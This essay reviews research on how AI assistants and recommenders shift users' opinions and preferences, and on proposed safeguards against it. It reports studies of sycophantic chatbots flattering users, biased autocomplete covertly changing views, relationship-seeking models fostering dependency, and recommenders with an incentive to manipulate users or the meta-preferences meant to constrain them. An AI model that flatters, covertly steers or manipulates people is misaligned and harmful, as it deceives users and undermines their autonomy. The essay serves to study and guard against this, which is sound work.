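In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an AI assistant set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), these people were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They also leaned towards its view in a survey afterwards, so they probably hadn't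 just accepted its sentences for convenience.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended this to other topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people didn't notice that it was biased. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting by felons, and attitudes shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. The suggestions also moved opinions more than pre-written arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

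Warnings didn't help. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says this surprised the team because, in earlier research, warning people about misinformation beforehand or debriefing them afterwards had protected them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It describes how people writing with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ones on the screen. A warned writer can reject a suggestion, but she still hasn't come up with the argument she would have thought of alone.

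People who keep their new opinion after a debriefing might be standing by it, which would be a kind of endorsement. They might also be unable to undo the change, or not believe that it happened to them. The choice-blindness experiments give some reason to suspect disbelief, because participants defended answers they had never given.

These experiments also don't separate beliefs from preferences. Someone may turn against the death penalty because she now doubts that it deters murder, or because she has come to care more about mercy, and either change could produce the same half-point shift. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* shows more clearly what changed. People rated two political candidates before and after an AI assistant gave them answers that favoured one. In one group, after a single question and answer, the favoured candidate's average rating for trust rose by 0.66 points and the rival's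 fell by 0.61. Voting preferences also shifted toward the favoured candidate. A voter who trusts one candidate more and the other less can switch sides without any change in what she wants from a politician.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) came closer to recording two layers of preference. They had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and 11,091 others read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. AI made the writers seem more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even when they knew about the distortions. When the researchers trained reward models to reduce the distortions people disliked, people accepted the resulting text less often.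 The experiment measured how writers come across, not how their own wants change. But it shows that a developer who judged text by how often users accept it would favor distortions that users object to.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied chatbots that flatter people about their behaviour. They tested 11 AI models on requests for advice and found that the models approved of the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people.

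In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who got the other version, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. But they rated its answers about 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The other two experiments used imagined conflicts and found larger effects on judgement. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but this didn't reduce its influence.

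In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing one chatbot to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They didn't include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism. After eight rounds of being told they had behaved badly, some people may have become willing to apologise for something that wasn't their fault.

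Participants probably became less willing to apologise because their beliefs changed. A woman who has decided that her sister started the argument may no longer want to say sorry, but she may still want to be someone who apologises when she is wrong. On this reading, the chatbot left her second-order preference intact but stopped her from noticing that it applies. Participants' high ratings of the chatbot are also weak evidence of endorsement, because they often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "honest" and so misunderstood the advice they were approving.

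### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

Most of these experiments lasted one sitting. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 2,028 adults representative of the British population. Each participant talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship, and randomly assigned participants to them.

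They relied on a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to play a slot machine more and more while enjoying it less and less. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one. Differences are in points on a 100-point scale unless otherwise stated.

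| What people reported | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
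| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

Over the month, people came to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. Sadness at the end of conversations grew for everyone, but faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it.

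Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they grew sadder about stopping their conversations with the AI while coming to like it less. About 68% of participants grew sadder about stopping and about 41% came to like the AI less, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. There was one additional case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who talked to a warm version about emotional topics instead of a cold version about politics.

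This trial does more than the others to separate wanting from mood, wellbeing and belief, because it measured all four. It can't fully separate wanting from habit, since people may miss anything they have done every weekday for a month. Its main results also include no measure of whether people were glad to have become attached. A widower might enjoy his evening chat a little less each week but still be sorry to lose it, and his scores would be the same whether he was grateful for the company or ashamed of needing it.

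### Ratings and regret in everyday use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million everyday conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. The last two categories come close to measuring whether people endorse what they do. But a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm.

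Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 5,600 showed signs that a user had already acted against their own values. Some users had sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values or accepted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. The low share is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases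 by the user's regret. Users who regret sending a message are unlikely to give the conversation a thumbs up, and those who never realise the message was a mistake can't be identified this way.

Sharma and colleagues had no record of how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who want validation may simply rate chatbots generously. The conversations also can't show whether Claude made users want to be told what to do or only went along with a wish they already had.

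High ratings would matter most if training on them made later models behave the same way. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt and used a preference model (or reward model) to pick among them. Selection by a standard preference model did not reduce the share of disempowering answers, and raised it only slightly, if at all. The incentive therefore looks weaker here than in Williams and colleagues' simulations, where the training signal came directly from users who rewarded bad advice.

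### Ratings that move when tastes don't

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that people's ratings can change after a choice even if their preferences stay the same. They were criticising a classic experimental design in which people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected item's rating tends to go down, which psychologists had taken as proof that choosing changes what people like.

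Suppose 100 people each rate a thriller and a documentary 6 out of 10, but these ratings are rough. Half of the people actually like the thriller at 7 and the documentary at 5, and the other half like them the other way round. Each person picks the film they prefer, then rates both again. If the second ratings are accurate on average, the chosen films will average 7 and the rejected ones 5. This two-point gap appears although nobody's taste has changed, because the researcher has learned from the choices which film each person liked better all along.

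Chen and Risen had some people rate the items twice before choosing. When they sorted those ratings by the later choice, a gap appeared there too, which the choice couldn't have caused because it came afterward. In the example, this group would show the full two points, so only a gap of more than two points among those who chose between the ratings would suggest a real change. *Constructive Alignment* cites later research in which choices do change preferences, mostly when the preferences were initially weak or uncertain.

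A recommender can produce the same illusion. Suppose 1,000 new subscribers give thrillers an average of 5 out of 10 in a careless sign-up survey, though half of them would really rate thrillers 7 and the other half 3. The recommender identifies the half who like thrillers from their first clicks and sends thrillers to them. In a more careful survey two months later, the people who received thrillers rate them 7 and everyone else rates them 3. The recommender seems to have given 500 people a taste for thrillers and put the other 500 off, but it only learned what they already liked.

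Viewing records have the same weakness. A growing share of thrillers in a viewer's history may only reflect a growing share on her home page. If she clicks on a larger fraction of the thrillers she is shown, the recommender may just have become better at choosing them.

The company could find out by drawing 500 subscribers at random and sending them thrillers whatever they click on. Both groups would then contain about the same number of thriller-lovers. If thrillers don't affect anyone's taste, both groups should average 5 in the later survey. If the thriller group averages 6 and the other group 5, the recommendations caused the difference.

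A comparison group also helps researchers account for answers that drift on their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They began with a slight bias, giving one answer 52% of the time, and that rate fell to 49% with practice before they had seen any AI's answers. When an AI later disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. In the control groups of *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, support for the candidates moved by up to 7.1% even though the assistant favoured no one.

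### What random assignment leaves open

The experiments on sycophantic advice and relationship-seeking AI randomly assigned people to different versions, so the differences between groups are not an illusion of this kind. The ratings of Claude conversations did not involve random assignment, so they could reflect such an illusion.

Even a good experiment shows only an average effect. If a biased writing assistant moves opinions by half a point on average, everyone may have moved by half a point, or a quarter of the people may have moved by two points and the rest not at all. An individual who now supports the assistant's position might have supported it anyway, so the experiment can't show that the assistant changed any particular person's opinion.

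Evidence that an AI system changed what people want doesn't show that the change was unwelcome. Some people would be glad if a chatbot talked them out of a needless apology, and others would be appalled. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that doing so requires knowing people's meta-preferences.

Researchers could measure second-order preferences directly by asking participants in a trial like Kirk and colleagues' whether they would mind becoming attached to a chatbot, then asking again a month later. If both groups minded equally at the start, but those who talked to a warm version minded much less by the end, researchers could conclude from the random assignment that the chatbot had changed participants' second-order preference as well as their attachment. They still wouldn't know whether to go by the earlier answer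 or the later one.

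## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what does each take for granted?

Designers of AI systems need safeguards before everyone agrees on whether a person's earlier or later answer should count. Some proposed safeguards compare people's preferences with the ones they would have developed without the system. Others follow people's own meta-preferences, or appeal to ideal reflection or the standards of a good assistant. Each relies on an assumption that the system can't check by watching its users.

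### Penalising unnatural shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that a company predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before it releases the system. The company trains a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people picked. The model estimates each person's current preferences and how those preferences change in response to what the person sees. The company can then simulate the new recommender's effects without exposing anyone to it.

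Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they trust and penalise a recommender for departing from them, without trying to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change at all, and another is the way a person's preferences would have moved under random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. They would like to know how someone would develop with direct access to everything on offer and the ability to take it all in. Nobody is in that position, so they approximate it with random recommendations.

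In training, three versions of the user judge each item that the user picks:

score = r(current self) + ν₁ × r(initial self) + ν₂ × r(randomly served self)

Here r is how much that version of the user would value the item, and the designer sets the weights ν₁ and ν₂. If a recommender changes someone's tastes completely, the current self may rate it highly, but the other two won't.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who drifted towards preferences they expected to be easy to satisfy. Some preferences also made users more predictable, which created an incentive for the recommender to push users towards them. The table shows average total scores.

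| Who judges the items | No penalty, plans ahead | No penalty, one step at a time | Penalty, plans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Initial self | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Randomly served self | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% when the recommender planned ahead, but by only about 8% when it took one step at a time. With the penalty, the recommender offered things that users would also have valued under their initial preferences. The penalty worked nearly as well when the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of on the simulated users.

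The choice of weights can change the result. Over a year, the film viewer who loved documentaries about bridges would give thrillers 101 points and documentaries 48. Suppose random films would have left her taste unchanged, and the designer gives all three selves equal weight, as Carroll and colleagues did. Her other two selves would each rate a month of thrillers only 2, so each adds 24 points over the year and thrillers total 149. Documentaries earn 48 from each self, or 144 in total, so the recommender still converts her to thrillers. If the designer gave the other two selves a weight of 1.2 each, documentaries would win by about 163 to 159, and her viewing history can't show which weights are right.

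The method also assumes that random recommendations are a fair comparison. If nine out of ten films in the catalogue are thrillers, random recommendations might convert her too, and the method would count her new taste as natural. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. They also use "preferences" for whatever explains a person's choices at a given moment, so the initial self may have as many guilty pleasures as the current one.

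### Removing the motive

A penalty reduces the recommender's reward when it changes people, but leaves its incentive to change them in place. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) try to remove that incentive. They represent a system's situation as a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. In their example, the recommender's choice of posts affects the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect clicks, which are the reward. They prove that such a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path runs from the system's decision, through that variable, to the reward. Here a path runs through the user's opinions, so the recommender may gain by changing them. It might stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict.

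Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model predicts whether the original user would have clicked on each post. Changing the real user's opinions then has no effect on the reward, but the recommender still benefits from finding posts that suit the original user. The predictions must leave out the effect of earlier posts, so they suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

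Ashton and Franklin describe one safeguard as serving the user as they would be if they had never encountered the recommender. But people also change for other reasons, and a model of the original user would not reflect those changes. A man who signed up as a student and now has two small children would still get recommendations for nightclubs. The company could update the model with recent data, but those data would come from a man the recommender has been influencing for years.

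Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general version. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by deliberately interfering with it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their system scores each action as if the delicate part had followed its natural course, regardless of the action's actual effect on it.

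They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the new objective values the short way as if the person were still on the path, which makes it worth nothing, so it goes the long way. This agent never uses the person as a means to the ice cream, but it doesn't care about them either, so if they happen to fall in, it will take the short way.

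A recommender built like this would never show someone thrillers to make them a fan, but it would serve more thrillers to anyone who became a fan by accident. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is safe only if tastes are "stable", meaning that a system that isn't trying to change them is unlikely to do harm as a side effect. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but can otherwise be used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and others pull them in many directions, but they say that stability is hard to prove.

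Their own simulation of a recommender lacks this stability. It assumes that users become slightly more interested in whatever topics they see. The new objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Preferences moved faster when users saw the same topic often, which happens whenever a recommender is accurate. An accurate recommender can therefore change users' preferences even when its objective doesn't reward changing them.

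Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments can't identify the effects their objective relies on without further assumptions. In practice, a designer would need a good simulation of how people's tastes develop, or at least a rule of thumb.

### Changes that people want

Ashton and Franklin object that all three remedies ignore whether people welcome the way a recommender is changing them.

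This objection applies most directly to the penalty. If two shifts in preference are equally large and equally unlikely under random recommendations, the penalty is the same for teaching someone to enjoy opera as for giving them a taste for gambling. The other two remedies don't forbid a change the person wants, but they give the system no reason to help with it, so someone who wants to like mushrooms might learn to only by luck.

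A defender could reply that this is the right default. A system with a motive to improve people may do more damage than one that leaves them alone, and people who want to change can turn to friends, teachers and libraries. That seems reasonable for a news feed, but much less so for a language tutor or a therapy chatbot. A designer could make an exception for changes a person has asked for, but the system would then have to recognise a sincere request, which means learning about meta-preferences after all.

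### Letting people name their own biases

Armstrong's blog post *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes a system that starts with the preferences a person's choices reveal and uses the person's meta-preferences to correct them for bias. Something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. The post describes two kinds of meta-preference the system should look for. People disown some factors that influence their decisions, such as prejudice or worry. They also want their decisions to have certain properties, such as consistency over time, that the decisions often lack.

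On this model, the unwilling addict's craving is a bias because he rejects it, while the willing addict's and the wanton's cravings still count as things they want. Behaviour alone can't show whether a craving is a bias or something the person wants, so the model adds the normative assumption that the person decides.

Because of the words "at some level", the model also covers mistakes that people haven't noticed. Suppose a manager wants to hire on merit but keeps choosing graduates of his own university. He has never disowned this habit, because he doesn't know he has it, but he does disown favouritism. A system that spotted the habit could therefore count it as a bias.

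Higher levels can also overrule lower ones. Many people would agree with the rule that an option they reject shouldn't affect their choice among the rest. A dinner guest who accepts this rule may still take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy. If someone else had already taken the largest slice, she would have taken a smaller slice than she did, so her choice breaks the rule. She sees nothing wrong with it, and this third-order attitude exempts her choice from her own rule. In the post's simple version, higher-order preferences always take precedence. This seems too strong, and Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, later rejected automatic precedence.

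Meta-preferences can also be bad. A young man whose church taught him that loving men is shameful may sincerely disown his attraction to them. The model would classify his attraction as a bias, and an assistant that relied on the model might help him avoid the men he likes. A designer could give first-order preferences more weight in such cases, but then the designer would be deciding for the young man which meta-preferences deserve respect.

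An AI might also manipulate the meta-preferences it is supposed to follow. The post suggests using data that the AI can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year, so that the AI infers the person's past reward function rather than their current one. But behaviour, including speech, reveals only some of a person's meta-preferences. The AI could instead estimate what the person would have endorsed during that year if someone had asked. The post acknowledges that this makes manipulation possible again, because the AI can influence the answer by choosing the question.

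Even honest questions could lead the same person to endorse different ways of deciding. Suppose a lawyer is wondering whether to quit to play jazz. An assistant that begins by asking whether her plans fit together might lead her to conclude that she should decide by careful reasoning. If it then asks whether she approves of deciding that way, she reasons about it carefully and says yes. An assistant that begins by asking when she has felt most alive might lead her to trust her feelings, and trusting them will feel right too. Both sets of attitudes are consistent at every level, so asking about a further level won't show which is really hers. The assistant could give some weight to each, but it would need a reason for the weights.

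The post aims only to find preferences that are adequate for people to survive and flourish. It recommends staying close to the meta-preferences that people feel most strongly about. This makes sense for someone like the smoker who has tried for years to quit, but it gives little guidance about the lawyer, who may feel strongly about both reasoning and music.

### Asking for consent first

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender predict how an item will change a user's preferences and ask, before showing it, whether the user is comfortable with that change. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it. They note that a classification isn't a prediction of the film's effect, although it often lets people avoid films that would provoke certain reactions.

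Another proposed safeguard is for the recommender to tell users what it has inferred about their tastes. If it has inferred from a user's viewing that they love 1970s musicals, the user could say whether that is right. If it is wrong, the recommender could treat that viewing as an anomaly rather than a drastic change of taste.

For consent to work, the recommender has to predict how a film will change a particular viewer's tastes over, say, six months. That effect can't be measured from the film alone, as the amount of violence can. Experiments usually reveal only average effects, and the effect of one film is probably tiny. People would also tire of being asked before every film. Asking about a whole programme, such as a month of thrillers, might be more practical because its effect is larger and easier to predict.

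The wording of a consent request also matters. "Would you like to discover great suspense?" and "May we try to change your taste in films?" could both describe the same month of recommended thrillers. Ashton and Franklin admit that consent wouldn't end manipulation, because a recommender could first change what its users want to become and then ask their permission. They say nobody knows how easy this would be.

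### Five limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes that a system try to improve people's well-being, as best it can estimate it, while respecting five limits. The paper calls these limits meta-preferences, but they are rules the designer applies to everyone, not wishes each user has expressed.

- **Inner coherence:** the system must not cause too much conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values.
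- **Reflective endorsement:** the person must not look back and strongly prefer that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences must stay close to where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system must not be expected to increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

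The paper gives formulas for the first four. The condition for reflective endorsement is

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is the person's preference state at the end of it. D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person in that state would be with what happened. It is high if they would prefer some readily available alternative. ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction that the designer will tolerate.

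This formula relies on the person's judgment at the end, after the system has helped to shape them. Suppose a system turned Frankfurt's unwilling addict into the willing one. Looking back, he would be delighted, so D_refl would be close to zero. His inner conflict would be over, so the change would also pass the test of inner coherence. Two of the five limits would therefore allow what he had fought against.

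Bounded influence is meant to prevent this kind of change. It compares the person with how they would have developed under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t] under π, E[θ_t] under π₀)

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every time t

E[θ_t] is the person's expected preference state at time t, π is the system's policy, and d is a measure of distance. B is a budget for the total influence over the whole period, and δ_max limits the gap at any one time. If the addict would have kept hating his craving under the baseline, making him love it creates a large gap, which can be ruled out by δ_max. The person who judges at the end then can't differ much from who they would have been without the system.

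This is a substantial improvement, but it leaves some gaps. A small push may be enough to reverse a close judgment, such as that of someone who only just disapproves of her gambling. The formula also compares averages. Suppose a system is equally likely to move a voter three points left or three points right. The voter is certain to move, but her expected position stays the same, so the measured influence is zero. A designer could fix this by comparing the full range of possible outcomes.

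The choice of baseline is a harder problem. *Constructive Alignment* says that minimal intervention may be the right comparison in some settings and a human tutor in others, such as education. It acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction. If the unwilling addict would otherwise have stayed addicted and miserable, a system that cured him would also create a large gap from that baseline. The limit depends on the size of a change, regardless of direction, so it could forbid the cure as well as the corruption.

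A limit based on epistemic integrity does distinguish between directions of preference change. It would rule out Bob's conspiracy theories and allow Diana's workouts, two cases that none of the eight notions of alignment could distinguish. But the paper applies the limit only to factual errors, not to moral disagreements, and someone can acquire a taste for thrillers without acquiring any false beliefs.

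The paper leaves the distance measures, tolerances and baseline for others to choose, and says these choices are partly normative. Writing them down has some value, because a company that had to publish its budget B would have to defend it.

### What people would want on reflection

Other proposals would have an AI serve the preferences that people would have under better conditions. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed.

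Parts of this idea are already workable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that try to satisfy the preferences a person would have if they were better informed. Suppose ice cream upsets Nadia's stomach and she doesn't know that the milk is the cause. An assistant could predict that she would choose a lactose-free brand if she knew, and it could easily check by telling her.

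But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this works only when preferences change because people learn or reason. Preferences also change through drift, deliberate choice, transformative experiences and adaptation to oppressive surroundings. A man who converts to Buddhism may know no more than he did before. If so, neither his old set of preferences nor his new one is a corrected version of the other.

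Full extrapolation also assumes that reflection leads to a definite result, but the lawyer's reflections could end in either of two places. Someone must also decide what counts as good conditions for reflection, and that choice depends on meta-preferences too, as Franklin and colleagues argued. The instruction to make people more like the people they wish they were is a particular problem when someone else has implanted those wishes. After her brainwashing, Beth wishes she were even more devoted to philosophy, so extrapolating from that wish would take her further from her old life.

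The AI's prediction is also hard to check. If an AI reports that Nadia would disown her craving after a year of careful thought, she can't confirm it without spending that year thinking. If she disagrees today, the AI can reply that she hasn't reflected enough.

Some researchers therefore look at how a change in values comes about rather than where it ends. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Nora Ammann's 2023 work on which value changes are legitimate, say that people can change their values voluntarily, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it better. They also cite her work when they say that a good assistant should let a person's values grow through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them.

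This fits many ordinary judgements. Someone who attends a weekly class to learn to enjoy opera is clearly in charge of the change, and Beth clearly isn't. But "acceptable" still needs a definition, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Christman's condition was one attempt, but Beth's brainwashers could satisfy it. A list of forbidden methods, such as lying and secret pressure, would be harder to get round, but it would miss changes that nobody intended, like the drift that Farquhar and colleagues found in their simulation.

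### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems that help people over long periods. A person's preferences vary over time, between situations and under the influence of other people. When they conflict, the system needs some further standard to decide which ones to serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using the standards that belong to the system's role. For a narrow tool, these come from the task, and for a general assistant, they come from the ideal of a good assistant.

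They suggest some of what that ideal includes. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that a preference in one situation carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know the best answer. It may give someone's values priority over their immediate requests. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade a user from acting in anger and refuse to harm anyone directly.

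Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this without saying so. When raters compare chatbot answers, developers usually ask them which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would enjoy more. The ratings are then evidence about a standard, and the raters' own tastes matter less. Developers could extend this by training assistants on people's judgements about good assistance, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention moral graphs as a step in that direction.

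The proposal has a practical advantage over the others because an assistant can follow it without first finding out which wants the user endorses. It can avoid flattery and hidden pressure, and explain why it is suggesting something, just as a doctor can know she shouldn't lie to a patient without knowing what he would want after ideal reflection. Other people can also inspect the assistant's conduct more easily than the user's attitudes.

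Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an assistant's standards to negotiate them, which assumes that people who disagree about how to live can agree on how an assistant should behave. That is plausible for lying but less so for the young man who disowns his attraction to men, because his parents, his church and his friends would give an assistant very different instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that social norms can be oppressive, and that raters who don't notice a kind of discrimination will produce systems that practise it. A company that writes the standards for its own product also has an interest in their content.

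The largest developers now publish standards of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company intends its model Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document directly in training and treats it as the final authority when other guidance conflicts with it, but admits that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let its models be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

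To apply a commitment like OpenAI's, someone has to decide which influence is manipulative. One possible test is whether users would endorse the influence on reflection. A chatbot can't wait for users to reflect, so it would have to predict their conclusion mid-conversation, from a few messages. A chatbot that had learned to please people might also predict too readily that they would approve. A narrower test would be more useful, such as whether the user would object to a plain description of what the chatbot was doing and why.

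### One viewer's thrillers

The film viewer's case is a useful test of all these safeguards because nothing about it is extreme. Her recommender showed her thrillers, she came to love them, and she is glad she did. Suppose she now rates thrillers 9 out of 10 but would have rated them 2 if she had been shown random films. The case has two versions. In one, she told the service when she joined that she wanted to broaden her taste. In the other, she said nothing, and the recommender chose thrillers because they were plentiful and would score well.

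The safeguards based on a comparison treat the two versions alike. Carroll and colleagues' penalty counts her new taste as unnatural in both, although with equal weights the penalty is too small to stop the recommender. Everitt and colleagues' recommender keeps serving her original taste for bridges, even if she had asked for something new. Farquhar and colleagues' recommender never tries to change her taste. But if it happens to show her a few good thrillers and she comes to like them, it follows her new taste, and she may reach the same result more slowly.

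Safeguards based on meta-preferences can tell the two versions apart if she has said something relevant. Armstrong's model accepts her love of thrillers unless she disowns it at some level. She might do so unknowingly, by objecting in general to companies shaping what she likes. If the system uses only data from before she started using it, that data won't include her love of thrillers, though it may include her wish for a broader taste. Ashton and Franklin's recommender would have asked her beforehand. The woman who wanted a broader taste would probably have agreed, and the other might have agreed or refused depending on how it phrased the question.

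Under *Constructive Alignment*, both versions easily pass reflective endorsement, because she is glad in both. For bounded influence, if distance is the difference in her rating of thrillers, the gap is 0 in the first month and 7 in every month after that. With a total budget of 50 and no tighter limit on the monthly gap, the total reaches 49 in the eighth month and 56 in the ninth, so the recommender would break the limit in the ninth month even though her taste hasn't changed since the second. Over a long enough period, any lasting change, including one she asked for, uses up any fixed budget.

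Appealing to ideal reflection would require predicting what she would think if she knew everything, including why the recommender picked thrillers. She might laugh and put on another thriller, or she might feel used and feel some distaste for her full list of favourites. Either reaction would be reasonable, and which one she had might depend on how good the last film was.

A recommender that met the standards of a good film adviser would have told her in the first month that it had few good documentaries about bridges, that she would probably come to like thrillers if she kept watching them, and that the company would benefit if she did. If she had agreed to be shown thrillers, the recommender would have treated her well both before and after her tastes changed. If she had declined, it should have kept looking for documentaries, and the company would have had to accept 48 points from her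 that year instead of 101.
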